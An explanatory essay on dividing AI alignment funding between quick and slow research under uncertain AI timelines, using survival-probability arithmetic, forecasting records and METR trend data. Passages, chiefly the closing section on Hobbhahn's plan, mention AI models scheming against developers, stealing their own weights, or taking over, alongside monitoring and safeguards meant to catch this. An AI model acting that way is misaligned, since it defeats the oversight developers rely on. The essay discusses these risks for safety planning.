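# Near-term or long-term alignment work when AI forecasts reach only a few years ahead

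## The choice and its basic arithmetic

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Some of this research gives a company something it can use within a year or two, while other work takes five years or more to become usable. Nobody can say with confidence when AI will become powerful enough to change the world, so researchers and funders have to divide their effort between quick and slow work without knowing how much time they have.

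A funder might have one grant to give and two good applicants. One is building a monitoring tool that reads through what an AI agent has done and flags any step that looks like an attempt to get around its instructions. It should be ready in a year. The other wants to work out a mathematical theory of when training gives an AI system the goals its trainers intended, and expects to need five to ten years. If the theory succeeds, it will be worth much more than the tool, but it may come too late for the systems that most needed it.

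Real funders face this choice. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 awards, and it puts total funding at £27 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the fund's research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The list in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* begins with information theory and cryptography and ends with monitoring and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points).

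Both of the imaginary applicants could therefore have applied to the same fund. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each would have described deliverables and a timeline. At the first stage, reviewers would have assessed whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. None of those criteria addresses the chance that powerful AI arrives before a project of that length is finished.

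### Near-term and long-term work

UK AISI splits the alignment problem into two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The monitoring tool relates to the first question and the theory to the second. Both questions are hard partly because developers can only test the systems they have. Good behaviour in today's tests does not guarantee good behaviour from a stronger system in an untested situation, and AISI warns that methods that work on current models may fail on later ones.

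Near-term work is alignment work that its planners expect to be usable within about two years. Long-term work needs about five years or more of human effort before it is usable. Many projects fall in between.

These definitions classify work by its time to payoff, regardless of subject. Near-term work often consists of experiments on current models and long-term work of mathematics, but there are exceptions in both directions. One of AISI's grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The idea is mathematical, but the project will test it at meaningful scale on the kind of network that companies already train, so people might use a good result fairly soon. Conversely, a researcher who experiments on current models every day may be seeking a complete account of how they reason, which could take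 a decade. The payoff date is the date on which a result becomes "usable", meaning that somebody can make a system safer with it, which requires more than publication.

A funder who doubles a team may get a batch of independent experiments done in half the time, but more money and people cannot shorten serial time, the calendar time a project needs because its steps must follow one another. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared such work to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to stand before builders can start the next. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues similarly that extra research effort speeds up technological progress in general only as far as people can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

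Suppose the theory programme consists of four problems, each taking two years and each depending on the answer to the one before. The programme takes eight years whether ten mathematicians work on it or a hundred. It is less clear how much alignment research has to be done in sequence like this. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of any other factor in the essay, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most.

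### Survival times leverage

The funder's deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives examples such as a system that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or one that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold for planning, because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, and plans that take longer are likely to be disrupted. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called it "the deadline for alignment".

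A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date of that arrival. "Short" and "long" describe where most of the probability lies. From a timeline the funder can read off a survival probability for each project, which is the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived when the project is due to pay off. (The survival in question is the project's, not humanity's.)

The other ingredient is leverage, the good that a given amount of effort does in a scenario, supposing that the scenario occurs. The term comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that separates the probability of each scenario from the impact a strategy would have in it. Multiplying the two gives the base formula:

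**expected value = survival probability at the payoff date × leverage**

The base formula is a special case of a longer sum. For each possible arrival year, a funder would multiply the chance that AI arrives that year by the good the project would do if AI came then, and add up the results. The base formula assumes that the project does no good if AI comes before the payoff date, and the same amount of good whenever AI comes after it. The sum then reduces to the total probability of the later years, which is the survival probability, times that fixed amount of good, which is the leverage.

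The simplest calculation assumes a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. The probability that a project gets through *d* years before transformative AI arrives is then (1 − *h*)^*d*. The table shows this survival probability for a hazard of 20% a year and for one of about 4.4% a year, which adds up to a 20% chance of arrival within five years. The "needed advantage" is one divided by the survival probability. It is how many times as good a project must be, if it finishes in time, to match one that delivers its benefits immediately.

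| Years to payoff | Survival, 20% a year | Needed advantage | Survival, 20% within five years | Needed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.05 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 9.3 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

At a hazard of 20% a year, a five-year project must be about three times as good as an immediate one, while at 20% over five years it need be only 1.25 times as good. The two assumptions sound alike, but the median arrival date is about three years away under the first and more than fifteen under the second. Ord uses a figure close to the lower one when weighing whether to write another book. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, which implies a higher hazard for that related milestone.

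The monitoring tool takes a year to pay off. If the hazard is constant, only the gap between the payoff dates matters. If the theory takes five years, it pays off four years after the tool and must be 2.4 times as good at the higher hazard, or 1.2 times at the lower. If it takes ten years, the figures are 7.5 and 1.5. So the funder's view of the timeline can matter more than the applicant's uncertainty about whether the theory will take five years or ten.

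The programme's value also depends on how much of the work is serial. If extra staff could shorten a ten-year theory to six years, its survival probability at the higher hazard would rise from 0.11 to 0.26, which alone would more than double the programme's value. If all ten years are serial, extra staff would not change the survival probability.

A funder who cannot choose between the two hazards should average the survival probabilities, not the hazards. With even odds on each hazard, a ten-year project survives with probability 0.37, the midpoint of 0.11 and 0.64. Averaging the hazards first gives about 12% a year and a survival probability of only 0.27. This figure is too low because most of the chance that a long project finishes in time comes from the worlds where AI arrives slowly, which an average hazard doesn't represent separately. Relying on a single median date is a cruder mistake.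 If the median were three years away, a five-year project would be given no value, though the table leaves it a third of its value.

Leverage deserves as much attention as the date, because it can make work on a less likely scenario more valuable. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used an earlier form of the formula, in which the value of extra work on a problem is the chance of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. The paper compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. The median estimate from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the early case about a fifth as likely as the late one. Extra work on the early case still came out around three times as valuable, mostly because far less total effort would go into a problem that came early. A second model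 used the same probabilities but assumed that work today attracts more work later, and in that model work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The inputs were a few guesses that varied widely from person to person, so the two results are better evidence of how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions than of what the answer should be.

### What the formula leaves out

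The base formula omits at least four things that could change the funder's decision.

- Late work may still help, because important decisions about AI will probably continue after transformative AI arrives; the newsletter Multiplier proposes planning around a distribution of such decisions instead of a deadline.
- People can hand unfinished work to AI systems, which might complete in months a theory that would have taken humans another decade, a possibility central to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*.
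- A funder can postpone some effort until more is known, though Forethought cautions that not all work for long timelines can wait without cost.
- The research may itself change the date, for instance when a discovery about how models work also helps companies to build stronger ones.

### An unknown date and an unknown world

Survival probability accounts only for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The funder also doesn't know what the world will look like then. A theory finished years before transformative AI arrives can still be useless if it describes a kind of AI system that nobody builds any more.

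This problem grows with the length of the wait. In its essay on broad timelines, Forethought argues that if transformative AI came in 2028, the US president, leading companies and main technologies would probably be the same as now. By 2035 all of these could have changed, and the essay points out that large language models did not exist nine years before it was published. In its note on leverage, Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, transformative AI will very likely come from one of the current leading American laboratories. For 2045, it gives China and the United States about equal chances of being in the lead.

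Ord called this difficulty nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, and the more likely it is that work done now will address the wrong part of it. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so the discount on early work should be smaller for anyone who now expects a shorter wait.

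In the formula, uncertainty about the future world belongs under leverage. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and a theory that takes five years to develop has a 50% chance of still fitting the AI systems of the day. The theory then keeps 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its value, so it must be 2.5 times as good as an immediate project to match it. The changing world accounts for more of this loss than the deadline, which alone would require the theory to be only 1.25 times as good.

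The monitoring tool faces the same risk, which the base formula leaves out because it assumes that a finished project keeps its value forever. Suppose the tool is ready after one year and obsolete after five, because by then AI agents work differently. It will be in use when transformative AI arrives only if that happens during those four years. At a hazard of 20% a year, the chance of this is 0.47, higher than the 0.33 chance that a five-year theory is ready in time. At the lower hazard, the tool's chance falls to 0.16, while a theory that does not go out of date has a 0.80 chance of being ready in time. This comparison understates the tool's value, because real tools do some good before transformative AI arrives and people learn from them when building the next version. A theory may go out of date too. Still, a funder who discounts slow projects because they may finish too late should also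 discount quick projects because they may become obsolete.

### Four positions

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some think most effort should go to work that pays off within a few years. Others want the field to keep a substantial number of long projects, accepting that AI may overtake some of them. A third group would start long-term research that humans have no hope of finishing, because they expect AI systems to take it over. Still others prefer robust plans, which do acceptably across many possible futures even if they are the best choice in none.

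## How far ahead AI forecasts carry information

A survival probability has to come from a forecast, and many people doubt that anyone can forecast more than a few years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected predictions from political experts since the 1980s. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that in his research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". If the same were true of AI, a funder would have no grounds for choosing between survival probabilities of 0.64 and 0.11 for a ten-year project.

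The scores behind that remark are less discouraging. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser compared Tetlock's results for forecasts of one or two years with those for forecasts of mostly three to five, and found that accuracy fell less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The results left open how accurate longer forecasts are, because when Tetlock published them in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

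### Political forecasts over 25 years

Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

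Raw scores mislead when events are rare. If one country in ten changes its borders over some period, someone who forecasts 10% for every country scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any of them. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with this base-rate benchmark, and beating it suggests that a forecaster knows something about individual cases.

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 about secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair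 chance of being right.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual historical frequencies, which nobody knew in advance. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was only about half the benchmark's. On borders, both groups' error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and the specialists did no better than the other group. Error increased with forecast length on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear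 questions.

The nuclear specialists seem to have understood some durable causes. One explained in 1997 that powerful forces deterred many states that could build a bomb, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places where those forces might fail. But the result rests on few people and on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they posed easy questions about a placid period. Their data refute the claim that all forecasts lose their value after five years, but cover too few subjects to show which kinds of forecast last.

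The same forecasters tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. A constant yearly risk that gives a 20% chance over five years gives 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave later figures that were too low by this standard. A funder who asks an expert only for the chance of transformative AI within ten years may therefore overestimate the chance that it won't arrive by then. It would be safer to ask for the five-year chance as well and check whether the two are consistent.

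Transformative AI is also more like nuclear war than border changes, because it has no base rate. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters of transformative AI will get only one outcome, which is weak evidence about whose probability was right.

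### Forecasts on public platforms

Muehlhauser looked for other large collections of forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead, and learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. To score it, a judge today would have to decide whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests should count.

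Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project were about events only one to six months ahead. The project measured how often people put more than 50% on the answer that turned out to be right. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly as well as chance on this measure. Superforecasters, the participants with the best records, did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year.

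The public record contains few scored forecasts that look more than about a year ahead, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of PredictionBook and Metaculus, two websites that collect and score predictions. People on both sites overestimated the chance that the events they were forecasting would happen.

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, uses data from the same two sites, PredictionBook and Metaculus. Within a single question, forecasts became more accurate as the resolution date approached. Across all the forecasts on PredictionBook, however, those made closer to resolution were no more accurate than the rest. One likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future. On Metaculus, long-running questions more often concern unlikely events, for which it is easy to get a good Brier score. Scoring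 each forecast against the average for its own question removes this distortion, and forecasts made further ahead then do slightly worse on both sites.

AI questions seem hard, but not impossible, to forecast. On yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207, only modestly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Its forecasters did better on questions that asked for a number or a date.

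### The record on AI

Over the past two years, AI forecasts have gone wrong at quite short range, mostly by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions from several groups, including a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress. Todd also checked predictions from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes experts and superforecasters, and which Todd joined in August 2025.

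| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
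| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median in the survey) | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking, because the researchers had published at top AI conferences and the event came 28 years before their median date. Todd was also far off, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* did well for such an aggressive scenario, since overall progress ran at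 70–90% of the speed it described.

Todd chose this period knowing how it had gone, and most of the questions concern test scores and revenue. Most of the forecasters were right about wider effects, expecting little change in GDP or employment by now. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would continue. Todd often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and he attributes many of the errors in his own early forecasts to this choice. The faster trend did continue, and somebody who had simply extended it would probably have beaten most of the panel.

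Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI yet, but people have revised them so much that the older ones now look uninformative. Ord's Forethought essay cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the wait for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five in only five years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two surveys, but the combined forecast still had an 80% interval running from years to centuries.

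### Current forecasts and their definitions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, publishes his forecasts as full probability distributions and revises them often. In Ord's account from March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

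Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts three times over the rest of the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their timelines sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward that month, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

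| Made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028, median 2030 |
| March 2026 | Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
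| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

These milestones differ. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Ord's threshold depends instead on what AI could do to the world.

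Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 and the November date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher refer to different milestones, so the three-year gap between them does not measure how far the forecast moved. The March milestone is nearly the same as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In March, Kokotajlo's probability that it would arrive before 2028 must have been below 27%. In November, he and his co-authors gave probabilities between 35% and 65%, which is still a large change.

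The November forecasts also assume no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development, although the forecasters urge companies to make one. A funder who wants a survival probability has to account for that possibility. For example, if the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 40%.

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason they changed their minds was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. By their summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model,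 the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. One of its methods for turning the estimate into a date gives a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while another points to mid-2028.

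*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many similar revisions that followed the METR report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for a less demanding milestone, AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person does. Many of these people were reacting to the same document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

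A big revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was careless. Events with a 4% chance do happen, and forecasters should revise a lot when they see strong evidence. But they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because then they could make it immediately. Kokotajlo's record roughly passes this test, because his dates moved later between 2023 and early 2026 and have moved earlier since. The November episode is more worrying because Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model and could not firmly identify it, so they cannot be sure they have fixed it.

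### METR's trend

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, depends less on secret evidence. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

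A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year, compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted the faster pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size matters little for a forecast, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in four to five months.

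Small differences in the growth rate matter much more over five years than over one. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 270 hours after one year at the current pace, or about 90 hours at the older pace. Both are a few weeks of work for one person. After five years, it would reach about 2.8 million hours (roughly 1,400 working years) at the current pace, or about 10,000 hours (roughly five working years) at the older one. The trend is therefore a usable guide through the end of 2027, but a poor guide to 2031.

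To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must also decide what time horizon is long enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, their dates will be about three years apart at the current pace, and further apart if growth slows.

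METR's tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's explanation of the measure, cautions that AI agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on hard-to-score tasks is improving too, but nobody has a trend for it as long or as steady as the one for software.

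### Using a wide distribution

A forecast can supply the survival probabilities that the base formula needs even if it is too vague to identify a single year. Ord divided Kokotajlo's March distribution by US presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under that distribution, a project's survival probability is 0.72 if it finishes as the current term ends in January 2029, 0.37 if it finishes in January 2033 and 0.24 if it finishes in January 2037.

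These figures imply a yearly hazard that averages about 11% until 2029, rises to 15% in the following term, and then falls to about 10%. The fall makes sense, because if AI has still not arrived by the mid-2030s, something has probably turned out harder than expected. A funder who assumes a constant hazard based on the next few years misses this fall and is likely to undervalue the slowest projects.

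The November forecasts imply much higher hazards, between about 31% and 60% a year until the end of 2027. Under these forecasts, even a project of about a year, such as the monitoring tool, could arrive late. If the tool took until the end of 2027 to finish, its survival probability would be between 0.35 and 0.65, so it would have to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as something usable today.

A funder need not accept the November forecasts completely. Ord, whose median was still 2038 in July, put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 20%. If a funder gives half weight to that view and half to the November forecasts, a five-year theory has a survival probability of at least 0.40, even if its chance under the November forecasts is zero. With only a tenth of the weight on Ord's view, the minimum falls to 0.08, and the theory would have to be up to 12.5 times as good as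 an immediate project. Most of the disagreement over long projects can come from this choice of weights, which more precise forecasts about 2027 will not settle. Ord's figures also predate METR's report, so they may deserve less weight now than they did in the spring.

These probabilities need to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, but they don't need to identify the right year. Forecasters can be well calibrated on a subject they know little about, for example by always answering with the correct base rate. However, nobody can test calibration on an event that happens only once, and the recent record on AI suggests that the whole distribution should sit somewhat earlier than the average expert puts it.

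There is more reason to doubt long-range forecasts of what the world will look like than forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Tetlock's experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader and policy even within five years. Muehlhauser thinks that probably nobody can predict better than chance which party will be in power two elections from now. The state of AI in 2035 depends on several things that are similarly hard to predict. Ord suggests that by then a financial bust might have removed today's leading companies, and export controls might have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry. A funder can give each of these a probability, but has little reason to trust a plan that needs a particular combination. Long-term work is safer when it depends on conditions that are likely to last, as the nuclear specialists' forecasts did.

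Forecasts therefore remain somewhat useful beyond a few years, because some slow-moving facts are still predictable and even a wide distribution has practical value. Short-range forecasts can also be badly wrong. In December 2024 the typical AI researcher in the survey was wrong by decades about something less than two years away, and in August 2026 a specialist group gave less than a 4% chance to what it came to believe in November. Such errors can affect near-term projects too. The builders of the monitoring tool have to guess what AI agents will be able to do when the tool is ready, and if the time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, the agents they test it on will be much weaker than the agents it has to monitor.

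## The case for work that pays off within a few years

People who want most alignment effort to go to near-term work do not have to accept the November forecasts. They might give a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If it hasn't happened yet, the chance of it happening in a given year is then about 11% at first and 15% later. These figures leave an even chance that the field has more than five years, so probability alone does not justify favoring near-term work. Supporters also argue that effort makes more difference if AI comes early, and that near-term work is still useful if AI comes late, whereas slow work is mostly useless if AI comes early.

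### Leverage when AI comes early

If transformative AI arrives in three years, people will have done far less safety work than if it arrives in twenty, so an extra researcher makes a bigger difference. This neglectedness accounted for most of the advantage Cotton-Barratt found for early work.

A funder who splits effort equally today between early and late AI scenarios gives the late one more work overall. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and 500 people work on safety throughout. If half of them prepare for each date during the first decade, each scenario gets 2,500 person-years. If AI has not arrived by then, all 500 can spend the second decade on the late scenario, which adds another 5,000. To give both scenarios the same total, all 500 would have to spend the first decade on the early one. This example assumes that work on the late scenario can wait, which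 is false for projects whose steps must be done in sequence over many years.

Early scenarios are also easier to prepare for, because the world will have changed less and researchers can work on systems that already exist. Supporters also expect people to make fewer mistakes when they plan for something concrete and close.

Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, since it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes within five years, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% otherwise. The early scenario then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the late one 4, so the early scenario accounts for 60% of the total risk despite being only 20% likely. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe would have good reason to concentrate on the early scenario.

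The argument from danger can reverse for a pessimist, because effort changes the outcome most when the outcome is in doubt. If the risk were 95% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival, extra work might achieve little in the early scenario and a lot in the late one. The argument is strongest for people who think early arrival is risky but survivable. Forethought disputes the general claim that short timelines have more leverage. Some supporters of that claim concede that work on making a good future better, rather than preventing disaster, may have more leverage if AI comes late.

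### Changing plans later

Funders can adjust their plans as new evidence about the pace of AI appears. A funder who prepares for advanced AI to arrive early and turns out to be wrong has years to change course, while the opposite mistake may leave no time. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. His earlier estimate was around 15%, and he warned that his guesses were unstable. Anyone who had planned around the lower figure had already lost some of their time to react.

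The loss from wrongly betting that AI will come early depends on how much near-term work is worth if AI comes late. The table compares a near-term project that is ready immediately with a long-term project that is useful only if AI takes more than five years. It shows how much good the long-term project must do in the late scenario to have the same expected value, where 1 is the good that the near-term project does if AI comes within five years.

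| Chance of arrival within five years | Near-term project worth 0 if AI comes late | Worth 0.5 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

At a 20% chance of early arrival, the choice depends heavily on how much value near-term work keeps if AI arrives later. If it keeps all its value rather than none, the long-term project must do five times as much good to be the better choice. At an 80% chance, how much value near-term work keeps hardly matters, because the long-term project will probably be too late anyway.

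Supporters expect technical safety research on current models and domestic regulation to carry over well if AI takes longer to arrive. They point out that reaching out to school pupils or slowly working towards elected office does little if AI comes soon. How well past alignment research has carried over is a separate, empirical question. Funders can switch to long-term work later, but they cannot build a research field or a theory in a hurry at the end, so if they put off all such work, they lose some of it for good.

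### A plan that assumes no breakthroughs

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he tried to give the best available advice to an imagined AI company. The company expects to build AI as capable as its top researchers by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn asked readers who expected such AI to take longer to give this scenario at least a 10% chance. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered a similar milestone likely in 2027.

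The plan has two minimum goals. The company must prevent anyone, including the model itself, from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the company achieves both, it can use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and then use the results to make the next system safe.

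Hobbhahn assumes no major breakthrough in alignment techniques, no big change in how companies build AI, and no major new treaty or legislation. Under these assumptions, researchers will have better versions of the tools they had in 2025, but none will be reliable enough to use alone. He sorts the work into two layers and thinks a plan that lacked anything in the first would very likely end in catastrophe.

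| Layer | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep models' written reasoning readable and faithful to how they actually decide |
| 1 | Monitor reasoning, actions and internal activity |
| 1 | Develop safeguards that work even if a model is scheming |
| 1 | Find out when and why models scheme |
| 1 | Build better tests of abilities and tendencies |
| 1 | Improve physical and computer security |
| 2 | Improve current alignment training |
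| 2 | Continue fundamental research, including interpretability (the study of how models work inside) |
| 2 | Make companies' safety reasoning public |
| 2 | Build a safety-first culture |

He would accept double the running cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high, in exchange for readable reasoning. He puts fundamental research in the second layer because he thinks it is too risky to bet on understanding the fundamentals first with two or three years left. He still wants it to continue, and suggests applying its methods to the situations where companies will need them.

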